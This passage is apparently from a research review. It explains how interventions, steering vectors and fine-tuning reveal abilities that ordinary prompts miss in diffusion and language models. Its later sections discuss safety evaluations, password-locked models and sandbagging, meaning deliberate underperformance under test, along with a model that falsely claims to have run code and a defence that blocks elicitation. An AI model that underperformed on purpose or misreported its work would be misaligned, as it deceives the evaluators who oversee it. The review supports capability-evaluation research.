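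| Intervention | What comes from outside the model | What the researchers choose or fit |
|---|---|---|
| Overprompting (Park and colleagues) | A more extreme colour value | One of 5 requests |
| Latent intervention (Park and colleagues) | A vivid blue and a large size to embed | One of 16 pairs of strengths |
| Imported direction (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | A direction from another model's training | A strength and a few other settings |
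| Prototypes (Wang and colleagues) | One picture of the target | A few prototypes and their weights |
| Fitted steering vector (Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues) | Pictures of the target | 5,120 or 8,192 numbers |

Wang and colleagues' digits also don't fit the definition of a hidden capability very well. Their model takes class labels as prompts, and only the combinations in training have labels. A missing combination therefore can't be prompted for in the ordinary way, so there is no failure of naive prompting to compare with the intervention.

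### When changing a part does more than changing the whole

An intervention can also succeed through a mechanism that the network never uses on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens when researchers copy one direction of a network's internal state from one input to another.

Take a component with just two numbers. The first differs between inputs A and B, but no later layer uses it. The second would change the output, but it is 0 for both inputs. So A gives (1, 0) and B gives (−1, 0). Now copy only the part of A's state that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1) into B. B's state becomes

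$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the output changes as if this component had distinguished the two inputs. But copying A's whole state would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged. Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in a language model, in a component that contributes almost nothing to the task they studied. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that further experiments confirmed, so the method can give correct results.

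Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the comparison with the whole state into a general control. Copying everything involves no fitting, so it shows what the network itself passes on at that point. They trained directions to produce the second input's answer, and in one small language model, the trained direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pulls the other way, and a training objective that always rewards a larger effect will seek out such parts. When they changed the objective to aim at the whole state's effect, most of the excess disappeared. (They note that other researchers dispute Makelov and colleagues' explanation in terms of dormant pathways.)

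A steering vector fitted to reduce a diffusion model's noise-prediction error is less likely to overshoot in this way, because the error has a definite target. The vector could still reach that target in an unusual way, especially at the bottleneck. This matters little for whether the frozen layers can draw a small blue circle at all, but it matters a lot for Park and colleagues' claim that the network has learned to treat colour and size as separate concepts, because a vector could produce the right picture without using that separation.

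A similar test for the circles would need no fitting. One could add the embeddings of "small red" and "large blue", then subtract the embedding of "large red". All three requests appear in training, so if the network then produced a small blue circle, it would be recombining what it had learned from them.

### Which controls would help

The most valuable control is to repeat the same procedure on an earlier checkpoint. Park and colleagues' interventions pass this test because they fail before about step 6,000. Zhong and Andreas's result makes the test more important for fitted vectors. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tested networks that had finished training. Fitting the same 5,120 numbers on an untrained network would probably fail, but this is worth confirming.

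Selection needs a different check, in which the researchers choose the strengths on one combination and test them on another. When only one combination is missing from the training set, they could choose the strengths that best turn large red circles into large blue ones, which are in the training set, and apply them unchanged to the small circle. The version with three concepts has four unseen combinations, so they could choose the strengths on one and report results for the other three.

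Testing random vectors of the same length would show whether any disturbance of that size tends to produce the target. A fitted vector can easily pass this test, because in 5,120 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any relevant direction. For the latent intervention, a stricter test would use another colour's direction. If pushing towards green also produced blue circles, the push would be doing something other than adding blue.

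It would also help to test the procedure on something the network surely can't do. No circle in training is green, so a vector that made the network draw vivid green circles would be supplying the colour, and success on small blue circles would then be weaker evidence of a hidden ability. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because their vectors usually couldn't control a colour that the training captions had left out, so those vectors can't produce just any picture.

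### Excess description length

Researchers who fine-tune language models face the same question. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. Afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether the examples taught the model the task or only elicited an ability it already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much information the model had to absorb.

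They treat prediction as compression. If a model gives the correct answer a probability $p$, it takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send that answer to someone with a copy of the model. An answer the model considers certain costs nothing, and a coin toss costs 1 bit. During fine-tuning, one records the cost of each answer just before the model trains on it. The excess description length, or EDL, is the total of these costs minus what the same number of new answers would cost after training:

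$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights before the model trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average loss on a new answer under the final weights.

Suppose two models are each trained on 100 yes-or-no questions. At first, both give the right answer a probability of 50 per cent, which is a loss of 1 bit per answer. After training, both give it a probability of about 93 per cent, which is a loss of 0.1 bits. One model reaches this level after a single example, while the other stays at 50 per cent for 60 examples. For comparison, a third model is trained on answers decided by coin tosses.

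| Model | Cost of the 100 training answers | Cost of 100 new answers afterwards | EDL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Improves after 1 example | 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 | 10 | 0.9 bits |
| Improves after 60 examples | 60 + 40 × 0.1 = 64 | 10 | 54 bits |
| Trains on coin tosses | 100 | 100 | 0 bits |

The first two models match in accuracy at both the start and the end of training, but one absorbed sixty times as much information as the other. The coin tosses give zero however long training lasts, because they contain nothing that helps with new questions.

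The EDL per example also changes differently in the two models as the amount of data grows. For the quick learner, it falls from the start because every example after the first adds almost nothing. For the slow one, it rises from 0 after 50 examples to 0.54 after 100, then falls to 0.054 after 1,000. Donoway and colleagues take a steady fall as the sign of elicitation and an initial rise as the sign of teaching. As a check, they describe an experiment in which first teaching a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, cut the information it later needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

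In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Donoway and colleagues instead limited the number of parameters they trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95 per cent took thousands to tens of thousands. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold only 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text, so most of what the model needed must already have been there. Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format, though. Donoway and colleagues warn that models learn this quickly, and they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

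The follow-up at ICML 2026, *Bits That Count*, measured EDL across several model families, on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. In many cases, a few bits from one example brought out a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching a new capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits.

The limit on information has to be tight enough to keep training from supplying a new behaviour, but loose enough to let it reveal an existing one. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, studied a model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. They trained a random 5 per cent of the weights in a small add-on, using examples of this behaviour, and got 64 per cent of the effect of training the whole add-on. The same procedure produced none of the effect for angry outbursts and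 recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model. When all the add-on's weights were trained, the model learned all three behaviours, and when too few were trained, it learned none, so neither setting distinguished the false claims from the other two behaviours.

### Applying the measure to the circles

Nobody seems to have measured EDL for a diffusion model, so applying it here is an extrapolation. One could fine-tune each saved checkpoint on a few pictures of small blue circles, using the ordinary request. One would then measure the bits needed to encode a picture instead of an answer, which a diffusion model's loss can bound if the noise levels are weighted suitably. The circle's random position would add bits to every picture, but it would add about as many after training as before, so they would mostly cancel out.

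If Park and colleagues are right, the information needed should drop sharply at the turn. If the network learns colour gradually, the information needed should fall steadily over many checkpoints, including ones where no intervention works yet. Tracking this quantity would provide the continuous measure that the experiment lacks. One could also keep the weights frozen and fit only a steering vector, one picture at a time, to see how much of the vector's 5,120-number capacity the fitting uses. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters for language models start to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation, and at 1 bit or more in teaching. If those figures carried over to images, a vector of this size could hold some 50 to 500 bits before it limited elicitation, and 5,000 or more before it limited teaching.

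Low EDL wouldn't settle the question entirely. Before the turn, the network may lack something as simple as "small circles can be blue too", which it could learn from a few bits and still have learned something new. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, so a higher learning rate can change the result without any change in what the model had already learned. EDL measures how far a model is from an ability under a given training method, and someone still has to decide how close a model must be to count as having the ability.

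### Success under some intervention, a cheap one or none

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) think that most researchers implicitly use a broad definition, on which a model can do something if it reliably does it under some background conditions. Park and colleagues' definition is of this kind. Harding and Sharadin argue that such a definition counts some coincidences as capabilities. For example, a language model told to answer 57 to every question will give the right answer to 23 plus 34 without adding the numbers.

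They propose instead that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and they put the word in quotation marks because they don't assume that models are agents. It isn't obvious what trying would mean for a network that draws circles. But the instruction to say 57 fails as soon as the sum changes, which suggests a practical test of whether an intervention works beyond the case it was made for. A direction for blue, for example, should turn large red circles blue as well as small ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues' imported direction does well on this test, because it helps with many different exam questions and can't contain the answers to them all. A vector fitted to a single target has yet to pass such a test, and one could start by adding it to requests for other shapes.

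Another problem is deciding what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function and treat the prompt and other surrounding machinery as background conditions. They add that anything fixed across all tests is better treated as part of the model, and that sufficiently complex additions create a new model. On this view, a steering vector switched on for one request is a background condition. If a company built the same vector into every copy of its model, the ability would belong to the combined system, and whether the original network had it would be a much less interesting question.

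Balasubramanian and colleagues call a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out and absent if the model needs training. This rule is easy to apply, but it treats a capability as latent if it takes a fitted vector of 8,192 numbers and absent if it takes training 10 random parameters, although the vector could add far more information. A limit on added information would classify these cases more sensibly. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of language models that also take images, reports separate scores instead of a single verdict. Natural capability is how well a model does a task unaided, and intrinsic capability is how well it does when given the correct results of the earlier steps. For the circles, these would correspond to success with the ordinary request and success with a good embedding.

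The right standard depends on the purpose. Someone who wants pictures of small blue circles needs the ordinary request to work, and by that standard some of Park and colleagues' networks never gained the ability. If interventions that take little effort count, all of the networks had it from about step 6,000. If any intervention counts, they may have had it earlier, because a vector fitted to pictures of the target might succeed at a checkpoint where a push towards blue still fails.

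## Evidence from photographs and large image models

The experimenter controls nearly everything that varies in the circle pictures. Photographs of faces vary in many unlabeled ways, so results from the circles may not carry over to them. Park and colleagues therefore trained their diffusion model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for features such as hats and smiles. They shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and trained for two million gradient steps, a hundred times as many as for the circles.

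### Women wearing hats

One experiment used two concepts, gender and whether the person wears a hat. The training images included every combination except women with hats. The conditioning vector had four numbers, two for each concept, with 1 for the chosen value and 0 for the other.

When prompted naively for women with hats, the model ended up producing images close to women without hats, so it appeared never to have learned to draw hats on women. A latent intervention did produce women with hats, and its accuracy began to rise near step 500,000. Park and colleagues plot the accuracy of both methods but give no percentages in the text, so the timing is clearer than the size of the gap between them.

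The gap lasted about 1.5 million steps, three-quarters of the training. This is closer to the circle runs in which the ordinary prompt never worked than to those in which it caught up after about 2,000 steps. However, Park and colleagues describe the directions and strengths of their intervention only for the circles. For the hats, they don't say how many settings they tried or how many runs the result covers.

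They also report only where the path ends in the hat run and don't mention a turn. In the circle experiment, the interventions began to work at the turn in concept space. If the path for hats never turned, someone watching for a turn would have missed this ability.

### Women smiling

A second experiment used gender and smiling, with 30,000 photographs in each class and smiling women left out. The outputs first moved towards women who weren't smiling. Park and colleagues expected this because gender probably has the stronger concept signal, though nobody can calculate the signal for photographs, since the process that generated them is unknown. The outputs then changed direction, as they had for the circles.

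The paper's main text says the model "learns to generalize out-of-distribution" after the turn, but its appendix reports no full generalization within two million steps. The outputs remained strongly biased towards the training classes, and progress on one concept made the other worse. The appendix gives more detail and is probably more reliable.

The run with smiling women shows the drift and the turn, but Park and colleagues report no intervention for it. In the hat run, interventions work before prompts do, but no turn is reported. Neither run can therefore show whether interventions start to work at the turn in photographs, as they did with the circles. That timing was some of the best evidence that the ability appeared suddenly in the circle experiments.

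### The same missing combination in finished networks

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also studied hats and gender in CelebA, with captions such as "a woman wearing a hat". They trained four small networks on each version of the dataset and generated 100 images for each target. They fitted the steering vectors to 100 photographs of the target combination.

The researchers began with 4,000 photographs of each of the four combinations. Prompting and steering through the embedding did about equally well, but women with hats were harder to produce than the other three. They suspect a hidden bias in the photographs. Park and colleagues' model may therefore have struggled with women in hats partly because they are hard to generate, and not only because they were missing from training.

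In another version, every man wore a hat and no woman did. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues then gradually added men without hats, which gave the networks the same three classes that Park and colleagues had used. Accuracy on women with hats rose gradually and was consistently higher under steering than under prompting. This comes fairly close to replicating the hat result, with a different network and text captions.

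This evidence covers only fully trained networks, so it doesn't show when during training steering would have started to work. The test also favored steering in some ways. The reported score is the better of the results from two places to intervene, and the steering vectors came from photographs of women in hats, so the vectors may have supplied part of the ability.

The other results were similar to those with synthetic shapes. Accuracy dropped sharply once hats appeared in fewer than about 1 per cent of the photographs, or 160 images. Accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when the captions left out one of the two concepts and to about 25 per cent when they left out both, as one would expect if the networks chose the missing concepts at random.

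### Tests on Stable Diffusion

The evidence from large models is much thinner. Park and colleagues tried overprompting on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and published example pictures in which it helped the model combine concepts. They call this a proof of concept and report no success rate.

They also found that CLIP places combinations of concepts at the corners of a cube, so that changing one concept means moving along one edge. Stable Diffusion 1.4 gets its caption embeddings from CLIP's text encoder, so the cube supports the assumption that a realistic embedding can keep concepts apart. But CLIP was trained before Stable Diffusion, so the cube doesn't show when Stable Diffusion learned to use that separation.

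Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards three things it often got wrong: a beaker, a person walking left and a rainbow in black and white. For each, they fitted a vector to the caption's embedding using 200 pictures. They then compared 50 images with and without steering, starting from the same noise, and published seven examples of each.

Steering worked best for the beaker. It turned some unrelated images into images of a transparent cylinder with measurement marks, and hardly changed images that already showed a beaker. Steering often failed to change which way the person was walking, and sometimes turned them to the right, although nobody in the 200 pictures was walking that way. The rainbow sometimes became a grey arc, but in other images it disappeared, turned into something like wood grain or kept its colours.

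The researchers think that beakers are too rare in the training data, that captions seldom mention direction, and that rainbows are nearly always in colour. They support this with word counts from about two billion training captions. "Walking" appears in more than 3.45 million of them, but "walking left" appears in only 431. The 1 per cent threshold can't apply directly to a collection this large, because even "walking" appears in less than 0.2 per cent of the captions, and Stable Diffusion can draw people walking.

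These examples may show only that ordinary prompts are unreliable, not that the model has hidden capabilities. Stable Diffusion occasionally draws someone walking left when asked, and it generated some of the pictures used to fit the vectors.

| Test | Intervention | Stage of training | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with hats (Park and colleagues) | Latent intervention | Successive checkpoints | Measured accuracy |
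| Smiling women (Park and colleagues) | None reported | Successive checkpoints | Measured path in concept space |
| Hats and gender (Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues) | Fitted steering vectors | Finished networks | Measured accuracy |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (Park and colleagues) | Overprompting | Finished model | Selected examples |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues) | Fitted steering vectors | Finished model | Selected examples |

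Only the hat experiment in the first row applies an intervention at successive points in training. For photographs, then, the evidence that interventions work before prompts do comes from one experiment with small images of faces.

### Early in training and early in generation

Many findings about large image models describe what happens "early", but this usually means the first steps in generating a single picture. For example, in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into features people can often recognize. They used the activations at the first denoising step to predict where each object would appear in the finished picture, even though the model's own estimate of the picture shows nothing recognizable at that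 point.

The score for each prediction is the area shared by the predicted and actual regions, divided by the total area the two cover. The average was about 0.26. Two regions of equal size with that score share about 41 per cent of their area, so the predictions are rough but informative.

The researchers also changed the features during generation. In roughly the first 40 per cent of the process, they could confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture. In the next 40 per cent, they could no longer move objects but could change the style, for instance to a cartoon. After that, their interventions changed only minor details.

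Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to use the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to answer questions about the final picture. At step 6 of 28, it was more accurate than a similar-sized model that was given a preview of the picture decoded at the same step. It could also answer questions about details that the prompt hadn't mentioned, such as the colour of a letter. Layout and lighting were readable early, while textures and colours became clearer later. Yamamoto and colleagues also used their system to steer generation, but this involved training an addition to the image model's weights, so it wasn't a latent intervention.

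A simpler method is to change the prompt partway through generation. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) switched from a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" to one for an old person, and measured how often the final picture showed the change. In five large models, weather and season generally had to be added early, while age and gender could still be added around the middle.

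There is good evidence that a large model settles much of a picture early in generation. But all three studies used fully trained models, whose weights stay the same throughout generation. The layout that Tinaz and colleagues detected at the first denoising step also appears in the final picture, whereas an ordinary prompt fails to bring out a hidden capability even when generation is complete. Because noise hides fine detail for longest, a diffusion model would probably settle the layout before the texture whether or not it had gained abilities in training before prompts could use them.

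Testing the claim about training would require applying the same intervention to successive checkpoints of a large model, which none of these studies does. The closest comparison uses much smaller models and comes from *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025). Bradley trained them on computer-generated scenes with one to three objects, gave them the positions of the objects, and then asked for more objects than they had seen. The model could place up to seven objects when the conditioning marked every object in the training scenes, but couldn't reliably place even three when it marked only one per scene.

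Bradley found that the successful model had learned a local rule: the noise estimate for each pixel depended mainly on the requested positions nearby. In checkpoints from early, middle and late training, this locality and the ability to place extra objects could emerge together. Locality is a useful measure because, unlike success under an intervention, it doesn't require counting correct pictures. But three checkpoints per model are too few to show whether locality appears slightly before the ability. Bradley also built the local rule into the architecture of a model that had failed, and after training, the new version could place up to nine objects. This result shows that locality helps, but it doesn't show what an earlier checkpoint could already do.

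### When a straight-line intervention fails

Park and colleagues take the early failure of their interventions as a sign that the model doesn't yet have the ability. But their latent intervention for the circles moves the embedding only along fixed directions, and a model might be able to draw the target without producing it at any point along them.

Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a similar problem in FLUX.1, a large text-to-image model. Ordinary linear steering adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a fixed vector $v$ to an activation $x$. They instead fitted a curve $\gamma$ through the activations for several levels of a concept and moved along it:

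$$x' = x + \gamma(z+\alpha) - \gamma(z)$$

Here $z$ is the activation's current position on the curve. If the curve is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary steering. Otherwise, the direction of the push changes along the curve.

For hair, researchers prompted FLUX.1 for five levels of curl, from straight to coily. They measured how far the activations for the middle levels were from the line between the two ends. On their scale, 0 means the change from the first level lies exactly along that line, and 1 means it is at right angles to it. Across the concepts they tested, every middle level scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7.

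Turning up the linear vector left the hair straight at first, then suddenly made it curly. Moving along the curve produced wavy hair in between. The model draws wavy hair when prompted, so it has the ability, but someone who tried only the linear vector might have concluded that it didn't.

In another test, Butt and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first three levels, and it still led to curly and coily hair. This isn't evidence of a hidden capability, because they left those hair types out when fitting the curve, not when training the model, and ordinary prompts for them work.

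The dates from Park and colleagues' experiments may therefore be too late. If the intervention reveals the ability and doesn't supply it, the model could draw women with hats by about step 500,000, but may have been able to earlier. An intervention can also fail because of when it is applied during generation. Tinaz and colleagues' push towards a cartoon style rearranged the scene when they applied it early, but changed the style when they applied it in the middle. Yamamoto and colleagues similarly warn that a wrong answer from reading activations may mean that the information is missing or that their system failed to extract it.

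A more flexible intervention is less likely to miss an ability the model has, but more likely to add one it lacks. To limit this risk, one could fit a curve at each checkpoint using only classes the model saw in training, from men without hats to men with hats, and then apply it to women. The labels give only the two ends of the curve, so finding its shape would require conditioning values between 0 and 1, and the model may not respond to those sensibly. If the curve started to work long before step 500,000, the ability would have appeared earlier than the linear intervention suggests. If the curve and the linear intervention started to work at the same step, the model would be more likely to have gained the ability then.

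## What the gap means for testing language models

Failing to notice that an image model can draw women in hats does little harm, but the same mistake with a language model could undermine the case for releasing it. Developers often argue that a model is safe partly because it can't do something dangerous, and that argument fails if the model has the ability but the tests didn't bring it out.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of its Claude models, contains an argument of this kind. In the section on misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions), Anthropic first claims that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

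Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, reviewed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. As a best guess, they agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so if Anthropic's tests missed an ability, the review probably missed it too.

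METR had much more access when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When a model is that close to a threshold, a modest error in measuring its ability can change the conclusion.

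### A failed prompt gives only a lower bound

Let $S(e)$ be a model's score on some task under a method of elicitation $e$, which might be a prompt, a steering vector or a round of fine-tuning. An evaluator tries the methods in a set $T$. People who use or attack the model can choose from another set, $U$. The evaluator measures the quantity on the left, but the safety argument is about the one on the right:

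$$\max_{e \in T} S(e) \qquad\qquad \max_{e \in U} S(e)$$

If users can do everything the evaluator tried, the measured score is a lower bound on what they can get from the model. It is an upper bound only if the evaluator used a method at least as effective as anything users might try.

The circle networks show how a test can give a misleading lower bound on what a model can do. Between about steps 6,000 and 8,000, someone who tested only the ordinary request would usually have missed an ability that a few requests for a bluer color could bring out.

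Which methods belong in $U$ depends on how the developer releases the model. If anyone can download the weights, anyone can fine-tune or steer the model. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and offers only a text box, users can't reach an ability that requires a steering vector unless someone steals the weights.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines capabilities by what prompts can bring out. Under this definition, a model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and it possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself provide the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating French words could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English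 dictionary.

They call a capability hidden from someone who doesn't know a prompt that elicits it, so whether it is hidden depends on the evaluator as well as the model. This definition is narrower than the one Park and colleagues use for the circles. It would count a capability as hidden if overprompting elicits it, but not if eliciting it requires changing the embedding.

### How far the comparison with the circles goes

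The circle experiment shows that a network can have an ability that the obvious test misses. We can infer little from it about how often this happens in language models, which are harder to test in some ways and easier in others.

Park and colleagues knew exactly which picture they wanted, had a classifier that recognized it reliably, and knew which way to push the model to get it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a language model could sabotage a research project has no single correct output to look for, may not know the best strategy, and has no obvious equivalent of asking for a more intense blue.

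On the other hand, the naive prompt for a small blue circle is one fixed list of numbers, while a request to a language model can take many forms. Evaluators already add worked examples, tell the model to reason step by step or give it software tools, and some of these techniques probably bring out hidden capabilities, as overprompting does for the circles. The gap between a careful evaluation and the best possible intervention may therefore be much smaller than the gap for a single prompt. But wording can matter in ways that few evaluators would think to check. Greenblatt and colleagues mention an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

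The timing also differs, because in many of the circle runs the gap closed by the end of training, and developers normally release language models after training has finished. A closer comparison is the finished image networks that still couldn't separate two concepts with ordinary prompts because the training data always showed them together. Language models also go through further training that discourages harmful answers. Greenblatt and colleagues cite growing evidence that many techniques meant to remove dangerous abilities only hide them, since people keep finding prompts that bring the abilities back.

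Finally, a language model might underperform on purpose because it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. The circle experiment has no equivalent, since a network that hasn't learned to respond to a dull blue fails whether or not anyone is testing it. The experiment is therefore evidence only for accidental gaps, and researchers would have to study language models themselves to learn about deliberate ones.

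### Models trained to hide an ability

Researchers know of few natural examples of hidden abilities in language models, and it is hard to measure an ability that nobody can bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with abilities they had hidden themselves. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker one when it didn't. Evaluators can use the password to measure how well the model can do, then test how much of that performance they can recover without it.

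The password-locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and their tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems and answering exam questions. When the model had to write a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries so little information. Fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked others as well, even when each subject had its own password.

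A model can hardly learn to program from one worked solution, so in these cases fine-tuning almost certainly revealed an ability the model already had. The excess description length of the fine-tuning would presumably be tiny.

Fine-tuning recovered much less of the hidden ability when the demonstrations were poor. Models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own hidden ability, and more demonstrations didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, because the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Human demonstrations would cause the same problem if a model had become better than people at the task.

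Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training reinforces the correct ones, recovered most of the hidden performance on code. It did worse on mathematics, where the weak behaviour the model had learned to imitate almost never produced a correct answer, so there was little to reinforce.

An artificial lock may be unusually easy to undo. In a test with very small networks, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, though still not much. They also warn that naturally hidden abilities may depend on context in more complicated ways. Nobody deliberately hid the circle networks' ability, so fine-tuning their checkpoints could show whether an accidental gap closes as easily as a password lock.

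### Activation methods catch up with fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., ICML 2025) is a benchmark that compared several ways of bringing out hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could work in this benchmark, but activation steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Because the latent intervention on the circles is a form of steering, the circle results seemed less likely to carry over to language models.

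Le and colleagues argue that the failure came from the kind of push used. In a locked model they examined closely, they moved an internal signal from its locked value towards its value when the model answers honestly. Accuracy stayed low until about 60 per cent of the way there, then rose steeply. A push in the right direction therefore has almost no effect if it stops short of that point.

When they set the signal to its honest value, they matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The table shows how much of the gap between hidden and displayed performance they recovered in different settings. (Values above 100 per cent mean that the model did slightly better than it does when answering honestly.)

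| How the ability was hidden | Task | Models | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Password lock | Multiple choice | 11 | 94–101% |
| Password lock | Writing code, code-specialized models | 3 | 92–105% |
| Password lock | Writing code, general model | 1 | 39% |
| Instruction in the prompt | Multiple choice | 5 | 24–100% |
| Reinforcement learning | Multiple choice | 3 | 95–101% |
| Password lock plus a defence that disrupts activations | Multiple choice | 1 | −11% |

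They also ran the method on the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 99 per cent of the gap on one model, 94 per cent on another and 44 per cent on a third.

The last row of the table matters most for safety testing. The defended model performed almost normally with the password, so it still had the ability. Yet neither the activation method nor fine-tuning recovered more than a small part of it. An evaluator without the password could have tried both, got the same low score twice and reasonably concluded that the ability was absent.

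A test can also err in the other direction, as happened with the benchmark's own defended model. Le and colleagues seemed to recover 89 per cent of the gap when they looked only at which answer the model favoured. The figure fell to 35 per cent when they counted only coherent answers, because much of the text the model generated was incoherent.

The method also needs a record of the model behaving honestly, which an evaluator may not have if the model is really sandbagging. The record could cover a different subject from the one being tested, so an evaluator could build it from harmless school science questions. But the method didn't work across different ways of hiding a capability, since a direction taken from models told to fail recovered nothing from models trained to fail.

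*Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) removed the need for honest behaviour by using a small set of questions with known answers. Across six locked models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, mean accuracy on new questions rose from 0.05 to 0.85. Fine-tuning reached 0.88, and the same models scored 0.92 when answering honestly.

The set had 40 questions with four options each, which means the correct answers contain at most 80 bits of information. They can't have supplied the answers to the new questions, so those answers must have come from the model. In one model, a single labelled question, containing 2 bits of information, raised accuracy from 0.04 to 0.59.

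These starting scores are low enough to make any evaluator suspicious, though. Guessing among four options gives about 0.25, so a model that scores 0.05 must be using its knowledge to avoid the right answers. A model that deliberately kept its score at a believable level, such as 0.5, would be harder to spot, and it isn't clear that the method would work as well on it.

Tan and colleagues found that their steering direction was nearly perpendicular to the one obtained from honest behaviour. An intervention can therefore recover an ability without reproducing the difference between honest and dishonest behaviour. That would matter to someone trying to explain how sandbagging works, but much less to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do.

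A different approach is to switch off parts of the model. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters that had been given an incentive to answer wrongly. Switching off selected attention heads recovered part of the lost performance, and more than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. Switching components off adds very little to the model, so even a partial recovery is good evidence that it already had the ability.

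Researchers made all of these models underperform. Le and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their method on sandbagging that arose naturally.

### Fine-tuning as a forecast of later abilities

In the circle runs where ordinary prompting eventually worked, interventions worked first, so their success would have been a useful forecast. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a similar signal in language models. They tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on four benchmarks, including school mathematics problems and a broad set of exam questions. With ordinary prompts, the weaker checkpoints did no better than chance. After fine-tuning on the task, models began to beat chance at an earlier stage.

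They describe a checkpoint's general quality by its pretraining loss $L$, which measures how badly it predicts text and falls as training proceeds. Accuracy stays flat until the loss falls below a point $E$, then rises:

$$\text{accuracy} = A\,\max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

Here $B$ is the starting level and $A$ is the slope. Fine-tuning on more examples moves $E$ to a higher loss, which means that weaker models succeed. With $D$ examples, the position of $E$ follows

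$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted to the data. To forecast when ordinary prompting will start to work, one follows this curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 1$ and that success begins at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and at 2.1 after 500. Each tenfold cut in the data lowers the point by 0.1, so a prompt with five examples should start to work at a loss of about 1.9.

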